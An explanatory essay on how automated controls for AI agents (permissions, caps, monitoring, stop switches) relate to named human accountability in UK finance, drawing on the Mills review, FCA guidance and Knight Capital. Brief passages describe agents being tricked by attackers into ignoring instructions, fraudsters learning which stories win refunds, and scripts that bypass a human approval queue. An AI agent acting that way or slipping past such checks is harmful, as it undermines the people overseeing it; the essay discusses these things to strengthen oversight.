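# Technical AI controls and named human accountability: where one ends and the other begins

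## What a technical control does and what a named person answers for

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out with software tools, for example by updating a customer's record or sending a payment. Organisations that run such agents rely on technical controls and named accountable people to manage them. Technical controls are automated safeguards that block, limit, check, record or stop what an agent does. A named accountable person is an identified individual who must explain and answer for a decision, a system or a business area, and who can face consequences if it goes wrong. Organisations disagree about where the work of the controls ends and the person's accountability begins.

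Each month, 10,000 customers of a hypothetical UK bank ask it to refund a fee or charge, averaging £60 per request. Paying them all would cost the bank £600,000 a month, or about £20,000 a day. An AI agent reads each request, looks up the account, decides, and pays without asking anyone. At three minutes per request, clerks would need 500 hours a month to do this, roughly three full-time jobs, and the bank has moved those clerks to other work. It has named its head of customer service as accountable for refunds.

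### The controls around the refund agent

The bank has six controls, which differ in when they act. Some prevent a bad payment, some detect it as it happens or afterward, and some limit or undo the damage.

Access permissions are the first control, and they prevent the agent from taking certain actions. The agent has its own login, which lets it read the account of the customer who wrote in and call the payment tool. It cannot change a customer's bank details or send money anywhere except the account that paid the fee. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs. It also recommends enforcing that limit in the system rather than in the agent's written instructions, which an agent can ignore or be tricked into ignoring by an attacker. A model instructed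 to "never change bank details" will probably comply, but if its login lacks the permission, the change fails whatever the model produces.

Rule checks are also preventive controls. Before each payment, ordinary code compares the proposed refund with the bank's records. It blocks the payment if the bank never charged the fee, has already refunded it, or charged less than the proposed refund. These checks catch only the problems somebody thought to write rules for, so a customer who invents a sympathetic story about a real fee passes all three. IMDA accepts that a second AI model may be a better checker for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, though a model can also misjudge a story.

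Spending caps are a cruder control, and the bank lets the agent refund up to £500 at a time and £30,000 a day. These caps limit losses but don't prevent wrong payments. If a fault made the agent grant every request it saw, the bank could still lose thousands of pounds in a day, though no more than £30,000. Permissions, rule checks and caps together make up the agent's operating limits, the set of actions it may take without asking anyone.

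Monitoring detects problems using a separate program that tracks refunds per hour, the share of requests granted and the number of payments to the same account, and raises an alert when a figure leaves its normal range. IMDA advises organisations to attach a response to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one halts the agent until a person has looked into it. A condition that sends a case from the system to a person is called an escalation trigger. Some of the bad payments have already gone out by the time it fires.

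Logs can also reveal problems, but only late, and only if somebody reads them. The bank's log records each request, the data the agent consulted, the result of every rule check and the payment. It doesn't change what happens that day, but it is useful weeks later, when a customer complains or an investigator wants to reconstruct what happened. This is why IMDA wants logs that nobody can delete.

The stop switch is a corrective control that lets a duty manager shut off the agent at any hour. This prevents further losses, but the bank has to find another way to recover money already paid. Shutting off the agent also leaves more than 300 customers a day waiting for an answer, so staff will hesitate to use the switch if there is no plan for handling requests by hand.

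IMDA also counts human approval as a control, meaning a step at which a person must authorise an action before the system carries it out. The refund agent has no such step, and nearly all of its controls apply to money leaving the bank. If the agent wrongly refuses a £60 refund to a customer who deserves it, no rule or cap prevents the refusal, and nobody reads the log entry unless someone has decided to monitor refusals.

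### Doing, owning, answering, paying

Suppose a software update silently disables the check for duplicate refunds, and the next day the agent pays 100 customers twice. This costs an extra £6,000, but the day's total stays under the cap. Who is responsible? "Responsible" can mean at least four different things.

The agent did the task. No clerk touched those payments.

The control that failed had an owner, a payments engineer who was responsible for keeping it working. Such failures happen to careful people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a safeguard in one of Jarmak's own systems that was meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault. It stopped blocking anything when a program it depended on was missing. In another of her systems, an audit found scripts that could bypass the queue where a person was supposed to approve actions. A control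 that nobody tests may not work, and testing it is the owner's job.

The head of customer service is accountable for the outcome, although she did not write the check for duplicate refunds and could not have repaired it. She has to explain why the bank let an agent pay refunds with only that check against duplicates, who was testing it, and what the bank will tell customers. Her bonus or job may depend on her answers. In UK finance, the Senior Managers Regime makes this kind of accountability a formal duty for named senior managers, who are personally accountable for defined areas.

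Legal liability is the separate question of who must compensate a customer, bear a loss or pay a penalty. For the duplicate refunds, the bank itself is most likely liable. Liability can fall on a company, and sometimes on a party that did nothing wrong, whereas accountability, as used here, always falls on an identified person.

IMDA reports that PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, separated these roles for an AI system that drafts sections of internal reports. An in-house AI team builds the system and maintains its guardrails. A technology risk team advises on controls. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone uses it. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the whole system and for ensuring suitable human oversight. An important difference from the refund agent is that PwC's specialists still see every output.

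Software developers make a similar distinction between doing the work and answering for it. When Jarmak adopts another contributor's fix, the record names the contributor as the author and Jarmak, the maintainer, as the person who answers for including it. Merging the two roles would either erase the author or blame the author for someone else's decision. The bank would make a similar mistake if it treated the engineer who maintains the duplicate check as the person who answers for the refund policy.

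### What a control cannot settle

Why is the daily cap £30,000? The software enforces that figure perfectly well, and would enforce £3,000 or £3 million just as well.

Somebody had to choose the daily cap on payouts, weighing delays for honest customers against losses to theft. The bank pays out £20,000 on an ordinary day. After a billing error, honest claims might reach £35,000, and a £30,000 cap would leave about 80 customers waiting until morning. A £60,000 cap would let the bank pay them all that day, but a thief who found a hole on Friday night could then take about £40,000 a day instead of £10,000, or £80,000 over the weekend instead of £20,000. The payment system can't determine which is worse, because that depends on how much the bank minds keeping honest customers waiting.

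A real payroll system shows the same division of labour. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company whose case IMDA includes, uses an agent to pay monthly salaries. Before each run, the human resources director declares a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then checks every action the agent attempts and blocks anything outside the declared terms before it takes effect. Even with enforcement this strict, the ceiling depends on the margin a person chose.

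Software can also set limits. A program could search the bank's years of refund data for the cap with the lowest expected cost and adjust it every night, and this may well work better than a manager's guess. A person would then no longer choose the cap directly, but somebody would still have to set the cost the program assigns to keeping an honest customer waiting, or approve the method that calculates it.

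Answering for the choice is even harder to delegate. A language model will write a justification for any cap if asked, and nothing happens to it if the justification turns out to be bad. The bank can replace the model but cannot call it before the board or dock its pay.

Residual risk is the chance and size of harm that remain when all controls work as designed. Suppose an agent still makes 100 wrong payments a month under those conditions. At £60 each, that is £6,000 a month, or £72,000 a year. IMDA notes that some residual risk will always remain, and that the organisation must judge whether it is tolerable. Risk acceptance is the recorded decision, by someone with authority, to operate anyway. A person must make that decision because it concerns the harm that caps and rule checks miss.

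### Five levels of autonomy

How much the head of customer service sees depends on how the bank has set up the agent. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial services, commissioned Sheldon Mills to review AI. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the human. The refund examples below are invented.

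| Level | Division of work | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person does the task and uses AI as a tool | A clerk handles the request and asks the AI to summarise the account history |
| 2. Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | The AI drafts an assessment; the clerk corrects it and looks into one disputed charge herself |
| 3. Consultant | The AI recommends or leads; the person guides | The AI proposes a £60 refund and asks whether a recent bereavement justifies an exception |
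| 4. Approver | The AI prepares; the person authorises | The AI fills in the payment, which waits until a clerk approves it |
| 5. Observer | The AI acts within set limits; the person monitors | The AI pays; the head of customer service reads the weekly figures and can have the agent stopped |

The bank's agent is at level 5.

The term "consultant" is ambiguous. Mills describes level 3, the consultant level, as "AI recommends, human decides" in one place and "AI leads, human gives guidance" in another. A clerk makes every refund decision under the first description, but under the second the agent may work through a pile of requests and ask for guidance now and then. Two banks could therefore both report level 3 and mean different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also presents a rival scale alongside this one, in which "consultant" is the AI's role and the AI acts only when a person calls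 on it. Anyone who reads the word in a policy document should check whether it describes the person or the AI.

The five roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), whose central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The paper illustrates this with one agent that has the same tools and receives the same research request at every level. Only the way it involves the user changes. At level 1, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent plans everything and asks the user for passwords or a sign-off, and at level 5 it delivers the report without involving the user. Requiring a clerk's approval for every payment would move the bank's refund agent from level 5 to level 4 without changing the model. The bank would have to decide separately whether to require approval for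 some refunds, and above what amount.

Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If the bank's old rule-based software already paid refunds without a clerk, replacing it with AI has barely changed the human role. The level can vary within a firm. The same bank may use AI at level 1 to help write complaint letters. In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Kirk, Toms and colleagues suggest that firms map their systems function by function.

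The biggest change along the scale is in what a person decides. At level 1 the bank's clerks make 10,000 decisions a month, worth about £60 each. At level 5 the head of customer service sets conditions instead. She might make a dozen decisions a year, about permissions, caps and alert thresholds, and a single decision on the daily cap governs 120,000 requests. Mills expects the same shift across financial firms as autonomy grows, but doubts that many activities will become entirely autonomous.

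There is less agreement on how much power the observer keeps. Feng and colleagues define a strict version, in which the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene. Mills describes a more active observer, who steps in when a system moves outside agreed limits. The head of customer service is closer to Mills's observer, since she can have a cap lowered tomorrow morning. But she cannot stop a particular £60 refund, because she learns of it only after the money has gone, if at all.

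### What is left to answer for

Mills concludes that at the observer level accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". The bank can always name someone, but it is much less obvious what that person answers for. Mills also warns that saying a person is "in the loop" will not be enough, and that firms will need to spell out what that person should do, what information they receive and when they can intervene.

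Suppose a group of fraudsters learns which stories lead the agent to grant refunds, and over a month collects 40 refunds of £55. The fees were real, every payment passed the rule checks, and £2,200 spread over 30 days set off no alert. No employee saw any of it. People disagree about what the head of customer service must answer for when she no longer sees each decision. On one view, she answers for all 40 payments, as she would if her clerks had made them. On another, she answers only for what she decided, which was to set the limits and alert thresholds and to accept whatever got past them. Critics of both views object to naming her if she lacked the information or the power to do anything differently.

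## The case for one named manager answering for AI in their area

If the bank's clerks had paid those 40 refunds of £55, it would seem normal to ask the head of customer service about them, even though she would not have seen those payments either. She might have read a few dozen of the 10,000 requests her clerks handled each month, but she answered for how the bank hired, trained and checked them. Supporters of the single named manager think an AI agent changes nothing essential. She chose what to hand over and on what terms, so she answers for the result as she would with staff or a supplier. Ben Player, a partner at the law firm TLT, takes this view in TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), arguing that directors and senior managers answer personally for how customers fare, whether a machine or an employee made the decision.

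Answering for all 40 payments means she has to explain why the bank let an agent judge customers' stories, what she knew about its mistakes, and why nobody looked at the pattern for a month. She can't reply that the agent did it. Answering for the payments doesn't mean repaying them or losing her job over them, and if her explanation is good, the matter may end there.

One person should answer for the system, even though many had a hand in it. The payments engineer can show that the duplicate check worked, the monitoring team that no figure left its normal range, and the supplier that the model performed as advertised. All of them are right, but the fraudsters still got £2,200. Somebody has to be in a position to decide that the parts were inadequate together, and to find the money to fix them.

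Keeping a manager accountable as automation grows also avoids a bad incentive. If her accountability shrank, she could lower her own risk by removing clerks from the process, whether or not the agent did the job better. Mills adds that firms racing to adopt AI might put growth above everything else and treat regulatory fines as an acceptable expense. Personal accountability could counter this, since a manager would find it much harder to accept losing her career than a bank would to budget for a fine.

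People in finance have long experience of delegating decisions to others whose aims may differ from their own. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made this point when discussing AI agents in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He stressed governance and accountability and did not call for new regulations.

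The comparison with staff is imperfect, though. A clerk who thinks a policy is unfair can complain about it. Three clerks seldom all fall for the same story, while one agent may fall for it every time. The regulators' conduct rules also bind most bank staff individually, so each clerk carried a small share of the accountability, while the agent carries none. The manager therefore has more to supervise and fewer people to share the blame with. Supporters can accept all of this, because it affects how closely she should check the agent but doesn't change who should answer for it.

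### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers could escape blame by pointing to collective decisions. The regime later spread to insurers and most other firms that the FCA authorises. The FCA shares the work with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

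Suppose the head of customer service has overall responsibility for that part of the business and reports directly to the board, which brings her post under the regime. The bank must get regulatory approval before she takes the post. It also files a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what she is accountable for. A statement that covers "customer service" probably covers the refund agent too, but mentioning automated refunds would leave less room for dispute later.

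Her main legal exposure comes from what regulators call the duty of responsibility. Imagine that for three months the agent refuses refunds to customers who write in broken English. To discipline her under this duty, the FCA would have to show that:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement, in this case probably the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers;
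- the breach occurred in activities she was responsible for managing; and
- she did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in her position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The bank's own documents might settle whose area it was. The argument would then be about whether she asked for figures on refusals as well as payments, whether anyone tested the agent on badly written requests before launch, and what she did if a complaints handler warned her in the second week. The regulator should judge her by what she knew or ought to have known at the time. It also carries the burden of proof. Parliament legislated in 2013 to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but moved the burden to the regulators in 2016.

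Two managers could preside over identical failures, one having commissioned monthly tests of refusals and acted on the results but missed an unusual fault, and the other having never asked about refusals. Both must answer for the failures, but only the second seems likely to face a sanction.

Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, one of which requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate to an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. "Person" fits a clerk or a head of payments better than it fits software. The separate rule on effective control of their part of the business fits the refund agent better, because it applies whether people or software do the work.

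Sanctions include public censure, fines, suspension and a ban from working in the industry. The PRA has fined TSB's former technology chief, for example. Certain decisions that cause a bank to fail are also a criminal offence, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison.

The reforms of April 2026 grew out of proposals that the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA published in July 2025 to cut the regime's administrative burden. The proposals would give firms more time when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and let them update their Statements of Responsibilities periodically instead of after every significant change. These are changes to paperwork. When Mills described the regime three months after the reforms, it still rested on approved individuals, written statements and reasonable steps. Less frequent filing could matter for AI, however, because an engineer can double an agent's spending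 cap in a minute. If the filed statement is months out of date, the bank's internal records have to show who was answerable at the time.

### Why there is no senior manager for AI

One argument for naming a senior manager for AI is that banks already have one for finance and another for risk. *AI governance for financial services firms* (2021), which draws lessons from a forum run by the FCA and the Bank of England, said that either one person, such as a chief AI officer, could lead or several managers could share the responsibility. The choice would depend on how mature the firm's use of AI was and what skills its managers had. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a summary of responses to a discussion paper, recorded the view that existing governance structures and the regime were sufficient for AI risks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators likewise saw no need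 for a dedicated role when the House of Commons Treasury Committee took evidence on AI.

The refund agent shows why that position makes sense. A chief AI officer would know how the model works, but she would not decide which fees the bank charges or how generous it should be to a bereaved customer. If she answered for the agent, the head of customer service could treat its refusals as someone else's responsibility. Once every department uses AI, a manager responsible for all of it is responsible for nearly everything the bank does, which is already the chief executive's job.

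But a shared model can fail across departments. If one supplier's update disrupts refunds, loan letters and fraud alerts on the same night, three managers each answer for part of a problem that none of them can fix alone. This is a realistic worry. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which The Legal 500 summarises, found that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems firms reported, and 53% of those the firms considered highly material.

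If no role is created for AI, responsibility may also fall to someone by default. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention at many firms to settle on the chief operations function, because it is normally responsible for technology. Many people may be involved in approving an AI tool, rolling it out and keeping it working, and the operations chief is the obvious one to ask. For the refund agent, it would be sensible for the operations chief to answer for keeping the system running and managing the supplier, and for the head of customer service to answer for its decisions to pay or refuse refunds. Their Statements of Responsibilities need to set out the same split before anything goes wrong.

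### The argument over guidance in 2026

Managers who accept that they are accountable still want to know how much checking is enough. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's report on AI in financial services criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened. It told the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers over harm caused by AI. Later that month, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts were also asking the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

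The industry was less united. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, told the Mills Review that its members wanted clarity on how the regime applies to particular uses of AI. Some saw value in non-binding, scenario-based examples. Others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem, presumably because they feared that guidance would turn into rules.

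The FCA committed in March to providing examples, in response to the Committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA's *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* describes the policy as "no new rules".

Mills reported in July, before the examples appeared, and tied the difficulty to specific levels of autonomy. The Senior Managers Regime works effectively at levels 1 and 2 of the autonomy scale because people are directly involved in the work. It also works at level 3, where the AI recommends and a person decides, though that person may need to challenge the output effectively. At level 4, where the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it, the process is harder to oversee and the regime is more complex to apply. The regime's first "pressure point" is level 5, where a person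 only monitors the AI and the firm will probably struggle to produce evidence of meaningful human control.

Mills finds that formal accountability stays clear at all five levels, but also warns of a potential gap in which the regulator cannot identify a "de facto responsible party". Mills most likely means that the bank's documents will always name someone, but the person who actually shaped the outcome may be hard to find. For example, the head of customer service signed off the refund agent, but a supplier's engineer may have changed the behaviour that led to the outcome.

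The finding is Mills's judgement, based on 140 written submissions and many meetings rather than a string of failed enforcement cases. It also concerns the future more than the present. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The refund agent might not count as broadly autonomous, because its task is narrow and its caps are low.

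No firm asked Mills to change the accountability model itself. Firms wanted to know which reasonable steps apply, and respondents thought clearer guidance would make managers more confident about adopting autonomous systems. Mills thinks the strain could ease if future models become less opaque, or if better testing tools help managers show what they did.

### What the FCA found on governance

The FCA published the examples on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026), subtitled "good practice and areas for improvement". They draw on its supervisory work, its engagement with industry, and its programmes for firms to test AI systems. Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, introduced them at a Bloomberg event in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Rusu called for firms to know who is accountable and for senior managers to be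 personally responsible for AI systems.

The publication fairly directly endorses having one manager per area. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that it treats it as good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in the business areas they run and to own its risks from the design stage. These managers don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand the AI well enough to oversee and challenge it. The board sets the overall strategy and risk appetite. Compliance, risk and internal audit staff need the expertise to challenge a system and the authority to intervene.

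The better firms had also defined what triggers escalation and what human oversight involves. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents, which may be difficult for a large bank.

The most telling failure was that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating a problem or challenging a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. At the refund bank, this would mean launching the agent in March and arguing in June about whether customer service or operations was responsible for refusals. Other firms had no formal process for testing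 and approving uses of AI, so they lacked the records to show what they had approved. Some didn't adapt their monitoring when their systems changed.

Firms also relied too much on vendors' claims and human review. Some accepted vendors' claims without testing them, although firms remain accountable for AI services they outsource. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) describes the FCA's concern that manual checks can create a false sense of comfort while problems with the model or its governance stay unresolved. This concern matters for the named manager, who may be tempted to have a clerk check every payment and assume that she has therefore taken reasonable steps.

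These are examples, so they can't show how common each fault is. The Bank of England and FCA survey adds a little support. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of responding firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, and controls on data risks before deployment were more common than ongoing monitoring afterwards. A firm can rely on a vendor's assurance and also test it, so the 81% doesn't measure negligence.

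### Whether examples are enough

The FCA beat the Committee's deadline by more than two months. It produced 20 case studies and, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, a part devoted to senior managers and reasonable steps. It also said that the examples are illustrative, create no new requirements and prescribe no single model. It is unclear whether this is the guidance the Committee asked for.

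Rundle (2026), in the Investment Week opinion piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The head of customer service, for example, now knows that she should own the agent's risks from the start and understand it well enough to ask hard questions. But if she has someone read 50 refusals a month and another firm's good example involved reading 500, she still can't tell whether 50 is unreasonable for a system that handles £60 refunds.

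The FCA can fairly reply that reasonable steps depend on the firm, the system and the possible harm. A figure that suits a refund agent would make no sense for mortgage decisions. Any fixed number would also go out of date quickly and encourage managers to do no more than that. Rusu said the examples were "not intended to be static guidance", and the FCA plans to update them as the technology changes.

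The publication can have consequences even though it sets "no new requirements". A supervisor who visits the bank in 2027 can ask why it added governance after launch when the FCA had already criticised other firms for doing so. The manager will find that question harder to answer than she would have in 2025. Mondaq's summary advises firms to review their AI policies against the publication for a similar reason.

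On balance, the publication meets about half of the Committee's demand. It is practical, and it establishes that business managers can't leave AI to the technologists. But the Committee asked about the level of assurance expected, and the publication gives examples that firms may weigh for themselves instead of setting one. This omission matters most at levels 4 and 5, where Mills found that managers needed the help. The FCA says it is building six of the seven Mills recommendations into its current work, including the one on accountability for autonomous systems, so it may say more later.

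### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Supporters of named accountability often argue that harm spreads when nobody is answerable. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal seems to fit this argument well. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. A missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance.

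Software had a part in this. The tax authority used a risk-classification system to help select applications for closer checks, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using applicants' nationality as an indicator in that system was unlawful and discriminatory. But the demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law, not from the system. Officials applied that reading, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019.

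In its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. A fuller parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), again found failures in all three branches of the state.

Yet Dutch ministers were formally answerable to parliament for their departments. The ministry responsible for childcare policy and the ministry responsible for the tax authority that carried it out each had a named minister. Some people also noticed the problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of 232 families, and a senior lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The harm continued, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, years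 too late for most of the families.

The case supports the claim that naming a responsible person does little good when responsibility is split and warnings don't lead to action. It doesn't support the broader claim that naming someone prevents harm. The Senior Managers Regime addresses some of this. Under it, one person must answer for what she did after the warning arrived, and regulators can punish her individually. It is impossible to know whether such a duty would have stopped the Dutch authorities, particularly when the courts were telling officials that their reading of the law was correct.

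### Named roles inside AI developers

Companies that build AI models have also started to assign responsibility by role, though for a different kind of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. The May 2025 version, since revised, gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making sure the policy worked. This officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, dealt with reports that staff had broken the policy, and had to tell the board about breaches that posed a material risk. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic had announced in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, would hold the post, so outsiders knew whom to ask.

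This is closer to the AI role that UK regulators declined to create than to the head of customer service. It makes more sense at an AI developer, whose business is the model and whose worst risks come from it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, divides the work further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to allocate four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks. Executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks those activities create. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not run the activities that create the risks. A supervisory body oversees the arrangement, and someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance that it works.

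Under the Code, therefore, whoever runs an activity is still responsible for its risks, but someone else checks her work. The refund bank could easily do the same by having its risk department, instead of customer service, choose which refusals to examine. But signing the Code is voluntary, and fines under the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models fall on the company. An executive who approves a dangerous release may lose her job, but the Act gives no regulator the power to ban her from taking the same job at another developer.

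## The case for letting automated safeguards decide within limits people set

On the other view of accountability, software decides each case, other software checks it, and people set the limits and must defend them. The head of customer service would then answer for the caps and alert thresholds she chose, not for each of the 40 fraudulent refunds that got past them.

The main reason to let automated safeguards decide within set limits is speed. A shop's card terminal waits a second or two for the customer's bank to approve a payment, and a trading program can place and cancel an order in less time than a person takes to read it. If someone had to approve each of these actions, the service would stop, so any safeguard that acts in time has to be automatic.

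Refunds are different, because the bank could bring back its three clerks and have them approve every payment. People who say that human review of an AI agent is impossible sometimes mean that it would be expensive. The argument for the refund agent is therefore about where people's time does the most good. The head of customer service can spend a week on the daily cap, testing it against last year's claims and asking the risk department to look for flaws, whereas a clerk spends three minutes on a £60 payment. It also seems fairer to hold the manager accountable for a limit she chose with time and advice than for a payment she never saw.

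### What regulators and firms say about human approval

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a version of this argument in *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", and gave the examples of agents that shop and pay for consumers and agents that trade in financial markets. Existing rules were not written with either in mind, and Breeden thought "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" might be needed.

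This claim rules out human approval of every action, but a firm could still require approval for large or unusual ones. Breeden did not suggest that anyone should stop being accountable. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report from the same day, Seers read the speech as a potential shift from the Bank's long-held position that existing frameworks were enough.

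Firms had already told the Bank of England something similar at three roundtables in late 2025, one for UK-focused banks, one for the largest international banks and one for insurers. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that AI agents were straining two established practices, keeping a human in the loop and validating a model by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs. Participants no longer thought this kind of validation was fully effective for complex AI. Several suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the whole system's outputs.

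The summary does not identify speakers or include vote counts, and these firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers. Their risk departments were more cautious, and participants disagreed about whether that caution was excessive.

The Bank and the FCA also run a consortium of people from finance, technology companies and universities. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members expected human oversight to come under more strain as agents moved from back-office work to dealing with markets. The June minutes record the observation that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical in all contexts. Members suggested wargaming instead, where a firm tries to anticipate bad outcomes and tests how the system responds to unfamiliar data.

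An industry panel reported by the trade association techUK (2026) concluded that human oversight becomes "structurally impossible yet critical" once agents operate at scale. This makes more sense if people oversee the limits on agents rather than each action. The panel did propose building governance into the code that deploys agents, for example by giving each agent a managed identity and restricting where it can operate.

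Hong Kong's securities regulator has come closest to adopting this position. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that the regulator wants people to remain accountable throughout any process that uses AI, but does not require them to approve every output or action. It says firms should define what data an agent can reach and which actions it may take, and be able to monitor it and intervene effectively. These controls should be proportionate to the system's authority and potential impact.

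### The US market access rule

US stockbrokers have worked under a rule like this since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Some brokers had been letting fast-trading customers send unchecked orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name, so a fault in a customer's program could leave the broker with enormous trades to settle.

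The rule requires automated checks before each order reaches the market, and nobody has to approve an order that passes. The broker's systems must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is outside a set range or because they seem to be duplicates.

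People still have to set the limits and check that the controls work. The rule requires thresholds to be "appropriate" but leaves the numbers to the broker, who is supposed to know how much each customer can afford to lose. The broker must document its controls and keep them under its own direct and exclusive control, so it generally can't rely on customers to check their own orders. It must review how well the controls work at least once a year. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place.

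The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", and a reasonably designed control can still fail, so the certificate does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. But a chief executive who has signed it would find it difficult to say later that the checks were the technology department's responsibility. If a similar rule applied to the refund bank, the agent would still pay refunds without approval. The chief executive would sign once a year for the system that includes the £30,000 cap and the duplicate check, and would presumably want evidence that both worked.

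### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, was already subject to the rule when its systems failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC described the failure in an order of October 2013.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the market. The firm had written new code for the router, to be ready for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold, and it had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

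In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending small orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

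Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Once trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but no software enforced it. The tool for monitoring positions depended on people watching it and sent no automatic alerts. The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit, at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

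The SEC also found that the router had no adequate check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight had not linked its trading to firm-wide capital thresholds, and it had no adequate procedures for installing new code or for telling staff what to do in a serious incident. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 was defective because it did not state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, under 3% of what it had lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The order imposed no sanctions on any individual.

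Knight's failure is good evidence for automatic limits, because the people present had 45 minutes to respond and made things worse. It is not evidence that firms can leave the safeguards unsupervised. A person at Knight chose a limit of $2 million without anyone making sure that the software applied it. The yearly review and the certificate should have exposed that gap but failed to in 2012.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI agents

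Ordinary code can check a share order's price and size, or a refund's amount, against a limit. This works much less well when an agent refuses a bereaved customer or gives misleading advice about a pension, because there is no number to check.

Members of the Bank's consortium disagreed in February about how new the problem is, and some asked whether AI-driven markets pose different risks from older algorithmic trading. Members also noted that AI systems are less predictable than traditional software, which always produces the same output for the same input. This makes them harder to test. Knight could have found its fault by running the old code once, whereas an agent may handle a request properly 99 times and badly the next.

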